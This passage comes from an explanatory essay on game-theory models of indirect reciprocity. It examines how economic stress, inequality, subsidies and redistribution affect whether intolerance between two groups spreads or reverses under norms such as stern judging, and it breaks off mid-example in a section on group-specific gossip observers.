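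Glynatsi and colleagues offer another explanation of why stress makes no difference here. They call a norm "sticky" if a reputation lasts a long time, which makes a good one more valuable. Under staying, a good reputation lasts until the next meeting with a good recipient, so it lasts longer when good people are scarce, for an average of 1/(1 − ε) turns as donor. Stress also multiplies the help a good person receives each time by 1 − ε, and the two effects cancel. A good reputation is therefore worth b at every level of stress, and earning one is worthwhile whenever b is greater than c. Under stern judging it is worth b(1 − ε), which falls as stress rises.

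### Do strict morals protect?

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta describe the norms of family III as less forgiving. Based on this family, they predict that societies with stricter ethics resist intolerance better than those with a relaxed attitude to bad behaviour. In a talk on the paper, they called family III the stricter moral code and concluded that strict morals resist intolerance.

The two second-order norms give some support to the idea that strict ethics keep intolerance out. In a group that makes up 60% of the population, at b/c = 2, stern judging, the stricter of the two, keeps intolerance out up to a stress of 0.83, against 0.71 for simple standing. But this kind of strictness doesn't explain why family III is immune. Staying lets a good person help a bad one without any penalty, so it is more lenient than stern judging in that respect, yet intolerance never enters. Immunity depends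 on whether people can regain a good reputation without helping anybody who deserves it. "Strict ethics" is a loose name for this, because a society could be harsh about many offences and still be vulnerable in the model if it let people redeem themselves by refusing to help others.

The protection also comes with less mutual help. At ε = 0.7, residents of a family III population help each other in 9% of meetings, compared with 18% under stern judging. The rate would be 11% in a stern judging population that had split into two equal and mutually intolerant groups. A tolerant population under family III can thus have less mutual help than a divided one under another norm, so anyone who cares about both welfare and discrimination has to weigh the two.

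These results assume that people see every act and never misjudge one. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* reports that most of the leading eight norms fail to evolve when people form their own opinions from noisy observations. According to *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), the leading eight could not maintain cooperation in earlier simulations with private opinions, where they competed against players who always help and players who never do. Cooperation survived only with special additions such as empathy.

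Mistakes should be particularly harmful under family III, where an undeserved bad reputation takes longer to clear. In the model, family III keeps intolerance out of a population that already agrees about everyone's reputation, but the model cannot show whether such a population could persist when people make mistakes.

### What does economic stress stand for?

The claim that hardship leads to intolerance depends on interpreting ε as poverty. Glynatsi and colleagues also cite a lack of resources as one reason attempts to help might fail. This interpretation fits the model in one respect, because people don't choose to be poor and individuals in the model don't choose ε.

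In other respects, ε is a crude model of poverty. Each attempt to help fails with the same probability, regardless of what the donor has recently received or given away. Payoffs determine which strategies spread, but not how poor anyone is. A real shortage would persist and fall hardest on people whom others refuse to help, so it would be more like a lasting difference between people than a run of bad luck.

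The model also holds ε fixed, so hardship can lead to intolerance but intolerance cannot worsen hardship. Princeton SPIA's *Research & Policy Briefs* (2020) describes a model of polarization that includes both effects. In that model, people respond to a wide wealth gap by withdrawing from dealings with other social groups, and society becomes poorer because those dealings were economically valuable. If refusing outsiders raised ε in the donation game, intolerance would help create the conditions that favour it.

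Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta also count a low benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) as a sign of hard times, but hardship that affects everybody could move b/c in either direction. A poor donor loses more by giving, which lowers the ratio, while a hungry recipient gains more from a meal, which raises it. The direction matters a great deal, because intolerance needs a stress of 0.75 to enter a group of 20% at b/c = 3, compared with 0.24 at b/c = 1.2. Their argument is therefore firmer where it relies on failed help than where it relies on b/c.

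They also interpret ε as the chance that a secret cheat is caught, and on that basis suggest that intolerance spreads more easily in a society with a lot of known fraud.

This is hard to reconcile with Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's own earlier model, in which cheating and discovery had separate probabilities and a higher chance of discovery protected cooperation. In the two-group model, ε covers both, because every failure deprives the recipient and is visible to everyone. It can therefore represent cheating only if every cheat is caught.

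Known fraud can increase because more people cheat or because a society gets better at catching cheats. These changes have opposite effects in the earlier model, but both raise ε in the two-group model, so better detection would appear to encourage intolerance. Cheats also avoid the cost c, so selection would act on how often people cheat, whereas ε is fixed in the two-group model. Poverty is the more natural reading of ε, even though the model leaves out how poverty builds up.

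## Once one group is intolerant, does the other follow or does tolerance return?

If hardship has made group A intolerant and left B tolerant, what happens next depends largely on A's size, at least under norm families I and II. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta found numerically that tolerance can return to A only if A is a minority. Conditions also have to improve first, because no combination of stress and group size allows both the initial spread of intolerance in A and the return of tolerance. If A is the majority, intolerance can spread to B. Once both groups are intolerant, tolerant newcomers fail at every level of stress and every group size.

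When Martinez-Vaquero later let the groups differ in stress, tolerance still never returned. Once one group has become intolerant, that study describes the spread of intolerance to the other as almost unavoidable, a bleaker result than the earlier one. The later study used a different family II norm, IIb. Under stern judging, the equations for equal stress have an exact solution, which is less bleak when the intolerant group is small.

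### Who helps whom when only one group is intolerant

Let k be the share of Bs whom tolerant people consider good, and a the share of As. The As keep refusing Bs, most of whom are good, and each refusal gives an A a bad reputation among the Bs. Helping another A rarely repairs it, because that A usually has a bad reputation too. Solving the published equations gives

k = 1/[1 + (1 − y)ε + yε²] and a = εk.

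With A at 30% of the population and ε = 0.1, tolerant people approve of 93% of Bs but only 9% of As. They therefore refuse to help nearly every A, even though they aren't prejudiced against As. Martinez-Vaquero's numerical results also show people withdrawing help from a group that has turned intolerant.

The As approve of a share 1/(1 + yε) of one another, which is 97% in this example, up from 91% when everyone was tolerant. The As have little to condemn one another for now that none of them helps Bs.

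At low stress, a tolerant newcomer in A considers the Bs good and the As bad, and therefore helps only the Bs. Only the Bs help the newcomer in return. The newcomer earns (1 − y)(b − c) and an intolerant resident earns y(b − c), so the reversal succeeds when y is below one half, meaning that A is the smaller group.

Stress makes the reversal harder. For an intolerant group below one half, the exact condition is

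b/c > [1 + yε/(1 − 2y)] / [(1 + yε)(1 − ε)].

An intolerant group of more than half resists tolerant newcomers whatever the stress, provided b exceeds c.

### Why the tolerant group may follow

At low stress, an intolerant newcomer in B behaves almost like the other Bs, because the tolerant Bs already refuse nearly all As. The newcomer differs only in refusing a few people whom the other Bs consider good, namely the rare As with a good reputation and some Bs who have helped those As or their helpers.

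Each such refusal saves c and costs the newcomer a good reputation until their next turn as donor. That reputation used to bring help from everybody, but now it brings help only from other Bs, whom one meets with probability 1 − y. It is worth b(1 − y), so at low stress the second invasion succeeds when

b/c < 1/(1 − y).

At any stress, the exact condition is 1/(1 − y) times the threshold for intolerance to enter B in a fully tolerant population:

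b/c < [1 − (1 − y)ε] / {(1 − y)[1 + (1 − y)ε](1 − ε)}.

So A's intolerance makes B more vulnerable even though no one in B has changed their mind. The threshold rises by a factor of 1.43 if A is 30% of the population, and by a factor of 3.33 if A is 70%.

### A minority and a majority at b/c = 2

The table gives payoffs for b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, calculated from the published equations for stern judging. In each pair, newcomers spread if they earn more than the residents.

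| Step | A is 30%: resident | A is 30%: newcomer | A is 70%: resident | A is 70%: newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal: tolerant newcomer in A, B tolerant | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Second invasion: intolerant newcomer in B, A intolerant | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Return: tolerant newcomer in A, both groups intolerant | 0.26 | −0.17 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

If only a 30% minority is intolerant, tolerance returns to it and the majority stays tolerant, but if a 70% majority is intolerant, it stays that way and the minority follows. The minority's incentive to follow is small, 0.23 against 0.20, and disappears as ε approaches zero. In a finite population, where luck also affects which behaviours spread, such a small advantage could take a long time to have any effect. Tolerant newcomers in an intolerant minority have a large advantage.

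At higher stress the 30% group has more possible fates:

| Economic stress at b/c = 2, with A at 30% | What happens |
|---|---|
| below 0.42 | an intolerant A becomes tolerant again |
| 0.42 to 0.67 | a tolerant population stays tolerant, and an intolerant A stays intolerant |
| 0.67 to 0.80 | A turns intolerant, and B stays tolerant |
| above 0.80 | A turns intolerant, and B follows |

For tolerance to return, stress therefore has to fall far below the level at which intolerance started. If a crisis raises stress to 0.75, the minority becomes intolerant, and it stays intolerant when stress returns to 0.6, even though that level would not have made it intolerant. Stress has to fall below 0.42 or, if it stays at 0.7, helping has to become more valuable, with b/c rising above 4.2.

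If the crisis reaches 0.85 instead, both groups become intolerant and stay that way however much conditions later improve. This assumes that newcomers who do better eventually take over their whole group, which the model does not establish, and that the crisis lasts long enough for them to do so.

A group that makes up 70% of the population is much harder to make intolerant, since intolerance enters it only above a stress of about 0.88. But once it is intolerant, the other group follows at every level of stress if b/c is 2.

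### Why full intolerance is a trap

The only tolerant person in a fully intolerant population has to decide which of these people deserve help. Let a and d be the shares of As and Bs whom this person considers good. Every A refuses every B, and under stern judging refusing a B is right only if that B is bad. The more Bs the newcomer considers bad, then, the more As look good, and the same holds the other way round. The published equations reduce to

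a + d = 1 + yε(d − a) and a + d = 1 + (1 − y)ε(a − d).

At any stress above zero, both can hold only if a = d = 1/2, so the newcomer considers exactly half of each group good.

Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, got the same figure when every member of a population judges sternly but some miss an event or misjudge it. They attribute this to stern judging, which passes disagreements on and never repairs them, as it did between residents and newcomers in a tolerant population. Eventually, each person's opinion of anyone else is as likely to be good as bad. In the two-group model, intolerance alone has the same effect.

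Suppose the newcomer belongs to A, and take stress close to zero. They help half of everybody they meet, which costs c/2 per turn as donor. The Bs among those they help never repay them, because no intolerant B helps an A. At home, the other As condemn the newcomer for each B they help and for each respected A they refuse, so they consider the newcomer good only half the time. The newcomer earns (yb − c)/2 and a resident earns y(b − c). The newcomer falls behind by

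½[y(b − c) + (1 − y)c],

which is half of a resident's income plus the cost of helping half of the outsiders. This is positive whenever b exceeds c, so the return fails. The same comparison at higher stress shows that it fails at every ε.

When only one group is intolerant, improving conditions can restore tolerance because tolerant people are still around to reward a tolerant newcomer, and lower stress makes their good opinion more valuable. Once intolerance has taken over the second group too, no tolerant people are left, and better conditions only make it more valuable to stay on good terms with one's own intolerant group.

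The fourth rule of intolerance, which condemns insiders who help outsiders, has no effect when nobody helps outsiders. People who dropped it would act and earn exactly as before, so the rule could disappear by chance. If it did, and the As thought well of anyone in their group who helped a B, a tolerant newcomer would still earn less at low stress, by ½[y²(b − c) + (1 − y)²c]. With b = 2, c = 1 and a group that makes up 30% or 70% of the population, losing the rule shrinks the gap from 0.50 to 0.29. The newcomer still earns less because they disagree with the group about half of its members and give help that nobody returns.

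The norm matters too, but perhaps less than one might expect. Oishi, Shimada and Ito (2012), in *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity*, proved that stern judges who start with random private opinions end up in two camps that help only their own members, even though no labels divide them. *Exact Cluster Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity in Complete Graphs* (2024) treats such hostile camps as stable under stern judging, but finds that members of large populations come to think well of each other under IIb. In the two-group model, however, full intolerance lasts under IIb as well, because the four rules keep people apart.

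### Leaving together

These results are about newcomers so rare that they never meet. If many people became tolerant at once, they could reward each other.

The conditions above show what would happen if a whole group became tolerant at once. For example, two intolerant groups might make up 30% and 70% of the population, with b/c = 2 and low stress. If the 70% group became tolerant, tolerance could then enter the 30% group, and intolerance could not return to the majority because that would require b/c below 1.43. If the 30% group became tolerant instead, intolerance would return to it, because the majority would still be intolerant and b/c is below 3.33. A coordinated change by the majority would be enough to restore tolerance, but no member of the majority gains by becoming tolerant first.

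*Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline* (Stewart, McCarty and Bryson, 2018) describes a similar trap in a model without reputations. People in the model choose how often to interact with their own group and how often with outsiders. Interactions with outsiders bring larger gains when they succeed but fail more often, and a person close to poverty can't withstand many failures. When the economy declines, people turn to their own group because it is safer.

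In one version of Stewart and colleagues' model, an interaction with an outsider can succeed only if the outsider is also willing to interact. Polarisation is then stable in every economic environment. In simulations where people copy successful neighbours, polarisation spread as the economy declined and persisted when the economy recovered, even though everyone would have been better off if all had resumed interacting with outsiders. Stewart and colleagues conclude that reversing polarisation would take coordination, perhaps prompted by a shock that makes a shared identity matter more than the group identities.

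The two traps have the same basic cause. In both models, one person's openness is worth little unless someone on the other side responds to it. But severe hardship affects the traps differently. In Stewart and colleagues' model, people in a very poor economy may do best by taking a risk on outsiders, because only a rare big success can lift them out of poverty. *Inequality, Identity, and Partisanship* (2021) reports simulations in which a highly polarised population became less polarised after an economic shock of this kind, but stayed polarised in environments that did not encourage risk-taking. In the reputation model, payoffs are averages over many meetings, so nobody gains from taking a risk, and a fully intolerant population stays intolerant however bad conditions become.

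### Family III

Under family III, intolerance never enters a tolerant population, so a population with one tolerant and one intolerant group would have to arise another way, such as when an already intolerant group joins a tolerant one. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta found that tolerance can then re-enter the intolerant group. Intolerance can enter the tolerant group only if that group is a minority, and under a much narrower range of conditions than in the other two families.

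They also found that tolerance can sometimes return to a fully intolerant population through the minority. Under some of these conditions the reversal can also succeed, so tolerance might then spread to the majority. They call this spread a possibility and did not follow the population that far.

Tolerance looks less likely to return under judging (IIIb), where low stress makes the payoffs easy to work out. A lone tolerant newcomer keeps judging the intolerant people around them as bad, because those people refuse outsiders who deserve help and help insiders who don't. Only helping a good person restores a reputation in family III, so the newcomer eventually considers everyone bad and helps nobody.

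The newcomer's own group still thinks well of them after each meeting with an outsider, because an intolerant group approves of refusing outsiders. The newcomer therefore has a good reputation a fraction 1 − y of the time and earns by(1 − y), while a resident earns y(b − c). The newcomer earns more when b/c is below 1/y. At b/c = 2, this means the group must be less than half the population, which agrees with the numerical finding about minorities. With a group of 30%, the newcomer earns 0.42 and a resident 0.30.

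At this stage, however, the newcomer behaves and earns exactly like an unconditional defector. Its strategy is nominally tolerant, but it invades by taking help from its own group without giving any. The model cannot show whether such people would start helping each other once they were common.

Models without labels also suggest that family III makes hostile camps less permanent. According to *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* (2025), a single mistake in judgement can merge two hostile camps under staying (IIIa), but under judging it can only move individuals from one camp to the other. The two-group model assumes no mistakes in judgement, so hostile groups cannot merge this way in it.

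### Paying people to help the other group

If better conditions cannot undo full intolerance, an outside authority might try subsidizing help between groups. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta tested a subsidy that lowers the cost of helping the other group from c to c′, while helping one's own group still costs c. They focused on the extreme case c′ = 0, in which helping the other group is free, and showed results for consistent standing (Ib) and stern judging.

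Subsidising one of two intolerant groups could make that group tolerant under a limited range of conditions, and intolerance could not re-enter it while the subsidy lasted. The other group stayed intolerant. Subsidising both groups could bring tolerance to one and then the other, restoring a fully tolerant population that resisted intolerance for as long as the subsidy lasted. If the subsidy ends and conditions are still as bad as before, intolerance can invade again.

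The calculation for stern judging explains why the range is limited. With free help to outsiders, tolerance enters an intolerant group of share y, while the other group is still intolerant, when

b/c < (1 − yε) / [(1 + yε)(1 − ε)].

This is exactly the condition for intolerance to enter the same group in a tolerant population. The subsidy removes the cost of helping outsiders, but the newcomer's own group still disapproves of them half the time and helps them less. Their only advantage over a resident is that they help half of their own group instead of nearly all of it. This saving exceeds the lost help only when stress is high or b/c is close to 1.

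At b/c = 2, the subsidy lets tolerance enter a 30% group only if stress is above 0.67, and the 70% group then follows if stress is above about 0.70. Turning both groups intolerant one after the other takes a stress of about 0.80, so the subsidy can work under the same conditions that created the intolerance. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta noticed this overlap in their charts. But if stress has already fallen to 0.3, the subsidy achieves nothing, because tolerance could then enter the 30% group only if b/c were below about 1.2.

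Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta conclude that subsidies can only be a temporary measure and that better conditions are needed to make the effect last. Under stern judging, the authority has to subsidise both groups while times are still hard and keep paying until stress has fallen far enough for a tolerant population to defend itself (below 0.67 in this example). If it waits for the economy to recover first, the subsidy will no longer work.

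Making help to outsiders free for donors is the most favourable case for the return of tolerance. At a stress of 0.8 and b/c = 2, tolerance enters the 30% group only if a subsidy covers more than about 91% of the normal cost of helping outsiders. The model charges no one for this subsidy. Once both groups are tolerant again, 42% of all acts of help go to the other group, and the authority would be covering nearly the whole cost of each.

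A subsidy might work better if people had already stopped condemning insiders who help outsiders. If the subsidy then made helping outsiders free, tolerance could enter an intolerant group at low stress whenever b/c was below 1/y. At b/c = 2, it could enter any group smaller than half the population. Neither change is enough on its own at that ratio and low stress.

*The evolutionary dynamics of tolerance* (Correani, Di Dio and Garofalo, 2009) models parents who put effort into passing on their own attitude, tolerant or intolerant. A child who does not learn it from them copies a random adult. In this model, laws alone fail to spread tolerance. Society can stay tolerant only if the authorities keep intervening in children's education, and any interruption leads back to widespread intolerance.

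The difference comes from how stable tolerance is. In Correani and colleagues' work, a small change in what people expect of each other is enough to disrupt it. In the donation game, a tolerant population under low stress can keep out intolerant newcomers without support, so a subsidy that has restored tolerance can end once conditions have improved.

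## What does inequality between the groups change?

So far, both groups have faced the same hardship. In his 2023 paper, Martinez-Vaquero gave each group its own level of economic stress and kept the rest of the model unchanged. He concludes that inequality encourages intolerance, perhaps more than general poverty does, and that redistributing wealth can prevent an outbreak if it happens early enough. The published equations support part of this. Inequality can make a tolerant population vulnerable to intolerance, but under two of the family II norms, the equations imply that the richer group is the vulnerable one, not the poorer group as he claims.

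### From a Gini coefficient to two failure rates

Let ε_A and ε_B be the probabilities that a donor from A or B, respectively, means to help but fails. Overall stress is the population average, ε = yε_A + (1 − y)ε_B.

Martinez-Vaquero measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, the standard index of how unevenly people share income. It is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He takes a group's income to be proportional to its size times its members' chance of being able to help, so A's income is y(1 − ε_A) and everyone's together is 1 − ε. With only two levels of income, the coefficient is the richer group's share of income minus its share of the population. Written for A, this gives

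G = y(1 − y)(ε_B − ε_A)/(1 − ε).

An ordinary Gini coefficient is never negative, but here the sign shows which group is richer: A if G is positive, B if it is negative. Solving for the two failure rates gives

ε_A = ε − (1 − ε)G/y and ε_B = ε + (1 − ε)G/(1 − y).

Suppose A is a poor minority of 30%, overall stress ε is 0.3 and G is −0.1. Then ε_A = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1/0.3 = 0.53, and ε_B = 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.1/0.7 = 0.2. The As fail in more than half of their attempts to help and the Bs in one out of five. The Bs are 70% of the population and have 80% of the income, and the difference between these shares is the size of G. Bringing G to zero while keeping ε at 0.3 would lower the As' failure rate by 23 percentage points and raise the Bs' by 10. The Bs' rate changes less because their loss is spread over more people.

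A Gini coefficient of 0.3 is ordinary for a real country, where it reflects differences among millions of households. In the model, everyone within a group is equally well off, so the same coefficient comes entirely from the gap between the two groups, which is much larger than one might expect from the figure.

### Whom do people want to help?

Stress limits donors' ability to help, but it also changes whom others think worth helping, since onlookers cannot tell a failure from a refusal. To separate the two effects, Martinez-Vaquero looks at the intention to cooperate, which is the probability that a donor's strategy prescribes helping a given kind of recipient, before accounting for failures. The probability that the donor actually helps is this intention multiplied by their chance of succeeding, 1 − ε_A or 1 − ε_B.

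In a tolerant population under family II, the intention to help a group equals the share of its members whom people consider good. An A loses a good reputation only by failing to help a good person, so that share is

1 − ε_A/(1 + ε),

and the same formula holds for the Bs with ε_B. At a fixed overall stress, then, the intention to help a group falls in a straight line as the group gets poorer. The average intention across the whole population stays at 1/(1 + ε) however unequal the groups are. Martinez-Vaquero's numerical results show both patterns.

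This happens even though everyone is tolerant. Everyone, including the poor, prefers to help the rich, because the rich have the resources to keep up a good reputation.

When group A turns intolerant, the tolerant Bs lower their intention to help As by an amount that depends on which group is rich. The following figures are for an overall stress of 0.3 and norm IIb, which Martinez-Vaquero used for family II. Under IIb, helping a bad person leaves a good donor good and a bad donor bad. If A is a 30% minority and no richer than the majority, the Bs' intention to help As falls from 77% to 30%. If A is rich enough never to fail, it falls from 100% to 37%. Martinez-Vaquero calls this an escalation without intolerant newcomers, because the poor majority withdraws its help from the rich, intolerant minority by following its old strategy.

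### The poor who favour the rich

Martinez-Vaquero finds that a poor tolerant minority can cooperate more with the intolerant majority that shuns it than with its own group. In a population of 70% intolerant As and 30% tolerant Bs, with overall stress and G both at 0.3, the poor Bs cooperate about three times as much with the As as with each other under IIb.

The conversion formulas show what this case involves:

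ε_A = 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.3/0.7 = 0 and ε_B = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3/0.3 = 1.

G is at its maximum in this population because the As have all the income. The As never fail when they try to help. The poor Bs want to help the As more than they want to help each other, but they always fail. The factor of three therefore compares only their intentions, since they give no actual help to either group.

The intentions themselves follow from two equations. Let a be the share of As whom the Bs consider good, and k the share of Bs. Every B who acts as donor ends up giving nothing, which looks good only if the recipient was bad, so

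k = 1 − (0.7a + 0.3k).

The As always succeed and always approve of each other, so they help every A they meet and no B. When an A refuses a B, tolerant people approve only if that B is bad. When an A helps another A, tolerant people following IIb approve unless they considered both of them bad. Therefore

a = 0.3(1 − k) + 0.7[1 − (1 − a)²].

The solution is a = 0.911 and k = 0.279. Their ratio is 3.27, which matches the reported result. Under stern judging, helping someone is good only if that person is good, so the second equation becomes a = 0.3(1 − k) + 0.7a. Then a = 1 − k, and both shares equal one half, so the Bs are equally willing to help their own group and the As.

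The same calculation for the other family II norms, and for consistent standing, which Martinez-Vaquero used for family I, gives these intentions:

| Norm | Poor Bs' intention to help a rich, intolerant A | Poor Bs' intention to help another B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing (IIa) | 92% | 28% | 3.3 |
| IIb | 91% | 28% | 3.3 |
| IIc | 77% | 36% | 2.2 |
| Stern judging (IId) | 50% | 50% | 1 |
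| Consistent standing (Ib) | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Within family II, the outcome depends on how people judge someone who helps a bad person. The As mostly help one another. Under a lenient norm, they keep their good reputations even when the recipients don't deserve help, whereas under stern judging that help damages their reputations.

Under consistent standing, the Bs come to think badly of their whole group, themselves included. Donors with a bad reputation are supposed to help whomever they meet under this norm, so each B wants to help everybody. Martinez-Vaquero interprets this as sympathy among poor people that leaves them less able to punish those who really deserve a bad reputation.

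Favouring the rich does not require complete poverty, but it does require a lot of inequality. These figures are for IIb, again with overall stress of 0.3 and an intolerant majority of 70%:

| G | As' failure rate | Bs' failure rate | Bs' intention to help an A | Bs' intention to help a B | Share of meetings in which a B actually helps an A | The same for another B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
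| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 51% | 82% | 36% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 63% | 66% | 30% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 77% | 48% | 18% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 91% | 28% | 0% | 0% |

The preference reverses just above G = 0.1, where the Bs already fail in more than half of their attempts to help. At G = 0.2 the preference has a real but small effect, because the Bs can rarely help.

Under stern judging it never changes sides. The exact ratio of the Bs' two intentions is

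a/k = ε/(ε + 1 − ε_B),

which is below 1 unless ε_B is exactly 1. Tolerant people who judge sternly therefore always prefer their own group to an intolerant one, whatever the inequality, and are indifferent only when they have nothing to give. So the finding belongs to certain norms and is no general feature of reputation. The press release, AIP Publishing's *Fighting Intolerance with Physics* (2023), describes it as occurring in some scenarios but does not say that it depends on the norm.

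Experiments support part of the mechanism. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* describes experiments by Hackel and Zaki in which some participants were arbitrarily assigned more resources and could give more to others. They earned good reputations for it, and people who relied on those reputations reproduced the inequality in a new setting. This supports the idea that people mistake wealth for generosity, but it doesn't show that poor people keep favouring the rich when the rich discriminate against them, which is the surprising part of the model's result.

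### Which group becomes vulnerable?

Martinez-Vaquero next asked where each invasion succeeds, for every combination of the two failure rates and several group sizes, with b/c fixed at 2. He reports four main results for families I and II:

- Tolerant populations that resist intolerance when the groups are equal can become open to it as inequality grows.
- Making the threatened group richer can protect it, up to a certain level of overall stress in the case of minorities under IIb. But the other group becomes poorer, and intolerance may then enter there.
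- If the intolerant group is a rich minority, intolerance and tolerance can sometimes each invade the other. Neither state is then stable, and Martinez-Vaquero expects a mixture of tolerant and intolerant people.
- Once both groups are intolerant, no change in the two failure rates brings tolerance back.

The last result is easy to explain under stern judging. When both groups are intolerant, neither helps the other, so the Bs' wealth has no effect on what an A receives. A tolerant newcomer in A still considers half of each group good, whatever the two failure rates. The newcomer therefore compares with a resident as it would if everyone had the As' failure rate, and in that case the newcomer always earns less.

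The second result is hard to reconcile with the published payoff equations. Whether helping is worthwhile for a donor depends on how often other people manage to help those with a good reputation. As in a population without groups, the donor's own failure rate has no effect. If group A is tiny, nearly all of the other people are Bs, so intolerance enters A when the Bs are poor enough, however rich or poor the As are.

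For larger groups, solving the equations under stern judging in the same way as for equal stress shows that intolerance enters A when

b/c < (1 − yε_A) / [(1 + yε_A)(1 − ε)].

Overall stress still helps intolerance, but at a given overall stress, a lower failure rate in A raises the threshold and makes A easier to invade. This is because intolerant newcomers see members of A who are too poor to help members of B as loyal. In a poorer group, they therefore approve of more people and spend more of their effort helping them, which doesn't improve their reputation among tolerant people.

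The table shows the effect for a group that makes up 20% of the population when overall stress is 0.6. I solved the equations for IIb numerically, and the results follow the same pattern.

| Failure rate in A | Failure rate in B | G | Intolerance enters A if b/c is below (stern judging) | The same under IIb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.31 | 2.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.96 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | −0.15 | 1.74 | 1.84 |

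At b/c = 2 under stern judging, intolerance cannot enter this minority when the groups are equal, but it can when the minority is rich. So the first of Martinez-Vaquero's results holds here, and the rich group is the one at risk. Under IIb, intolerance enters the minority when the groups are equal, but not when the minority is poorer.

The equations also limit the effect of inequality. Under any family II norm, for each bit of help they withhold, intolerant newcomers lose at least as much reputation as a defector would, so intolerance can enter either group only if b/c is below 1/(1 − ε). At b/c = 2, this requires an overall stress ε above 0.5, however unequal the groups are. Martinez-Vaquero writes that inequality helps intolerant people prosper even when overall conditions are not too harsh. At b/c = 2, this can be true only when stress is between 0.5 and the level at which intolerance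 would enter even equal groups, which is 0.61 for a 20% minority under stern judging.

His account of the intentions agrees with the equations, so the disagreement is only about the invasions. The direction of the effect deserves an independent check before anyone builds on it, especially because the claim that poorer minorities become intolerant sounds the most natural.

Poverty might well make poor people more inward-looking in a model where it changes their own incentives. In *Inequality, Identity, and Partisanship*, for example, hardship has this effect because people close to insolvency cannot afford a failed interaction with an outsider. The donation game has no such mechanism.

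### Redistribution before and after an outbreak

In Martinez-Vaquero's model, invasions depend on how hardship is divided between the groups, so he asked whether moving wealth from one group to the other could prevent them. Redistribution changes the groups' failure rates, ε_A and ε_B, while overall stress stays the same. On a chart of ε_A against ε_B, this moves the population along a straight line, and the groups are equal where the line crosses the diagonal.

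He divides this chart into regions for each group size and norm:

- In the safe region, intolerance can invade neither group of a tolerant population.
- In the late redistribution region, intolerance can enter, but redistribution can still undo it after it has taken over the smaller group. This takes up to two steps. The first shifts wealth far enough toward the intolerant minority for tolerance to re-enter it. The second, if necessary, shifts wealth again to bring the now tolerant population into the safe region.
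- In the early redistribution region, the line passes through the safe region but not through any area where tolerance reliably returns to an intolerant group. Redistribution can therefore only prevent an outbreak. If it comes after one group has turned intolerant, the other group will probably follow.
- Everywhere else, the line misses the safe region altogether, and no division of the same total wealth keeps intolerance out.

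Suppose two populations have the same inequality between their groups, but one has higher overall stress. The less stressed population might be able to wait for signs of trouble before redistributing, while the more stressed one would have to redistribute in advance. Even the less stressed population cannot wait until both groups are intolerant, because redistribution no longer works by then.

In some cases of early redistribution, tolerance has a slim chance of recovering after an outbreak of intolerance. Wealth can sometimes move the population to a point where tolerance can re-enter the intolerant group, but intolerance can also enter the tolerant one. Martinez-Vaquero notes that neither is guaranteed to win.

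Martinez-Vaquero draws two requirements for a successful policy from the map. It should reduce inequality, since enriching one group at the expense of the other may only move the outbreak, and it should come before intolerance appears. AIP Publishing describes the second requirement less strictly, as redistribution early in the spread of intolerance. According to Martinez-Vaquero, acting at that point is soon enough in the late region but may be too late in the early region.

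The doubt about which group is vulnerable also applies to the map, because its regions come from the same invasion results. The formula for stern judging gives a different safe region. Each group contributes its share of the population times its failure rate to the total failure rate, so yε_A and (1 − y)ε_B add up to ε. Tolerance is safe when both contributions are large enough, and safest when they are equal. For two groups of the same size this means equal wealth, as Martinez-Vaquero recommends. If the sizes differ, the contributions are equal only when the smaller group is poorer.

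For instance, suppose b/c = 2, overall stress is 0.75 and the minority makes up 40% of the population. Tolerance is then safe only if each group contributes at least 0.33 to overall stress, where a group's contribution is its failure rate times its share of the population. If both groups fail at the same rate, the minority contributes only 0.30, so intolerance can enter it. If the minority's failure rate rises to 0.85 and the majority's falls to 0.68, the contributions become 0.34 and 0.41, and tolerance is safe. At this b/c ratio, no division of wealth protects a tolerant population when overall stress is above about 0.78.

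This result is not a reason to impoverish minorities. The policy conclusion depends heavily on details that have little to do with real poverty, such as intolerant people's approval of neighbours too poor to help outsiders. It is also based only on whether intolerance can start, not on the welfare of the people who would bear the extra hardship.

Martinez-Vaquero's map makes redistribution look better than it would in practice because his model assumes that it costs nothing. Moving wealth leaves total income unchanged, no one has to collect or administer it, and the group that loses does not resist. He therefore describes his results as the best case for what redistribution could achieve. The assumption matters most in the late region, where the first step transfers wealth to people who refuse to help the group that pays for it. The payers cannot object in the model, although their strategy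 is already to refuse help to most of the recipients.

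## Can groups turn against each other when nobody sets out to discriminate?

Groups can turn against each other even if everyone ignores group labels, as long as each group shares reputations only among its own members and occasionally gets one wrong. Nakamura and Masuda showed this in a model where everyone follows the same norm and helps whoever has a good reputation.

### One observer per group

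The model has an infinite population divided into n groups of equal size. A donor and a recipient come from the same group with probability w. Each group has one observer, who judges every donor by the common norm and shares the verdict only with that group. All observers see the same acts, but each has a small probability μ of recording the opposite of the verdict they intended. Donors help recipients whom their own group's record lists as good.

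Nakamura and Masuda chose this set-up because gossip travels more easily within a group than between groups. Modellers still use it, for example in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026), where an observer judges a donor and broadcasts the verdict within one group.

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, both judge sternly, and both records list everyone as good. One mistake can then spread like this:

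1. Anna, from A, helps someone. A's observer records her as good, but B's observer slips and records her as bad.
2. Boris, from B, meets Anna and refuses to help her. B's observer approves, because Anna is bad in B's record. A's observer sees Boris refuse a good person and records him as bad.
3. Adam, from A, meets Boris and refuses him. A's observer approves and B's does not.
4. Bella, from B, refuses Adam, and now A's observer thinks badly of her too.

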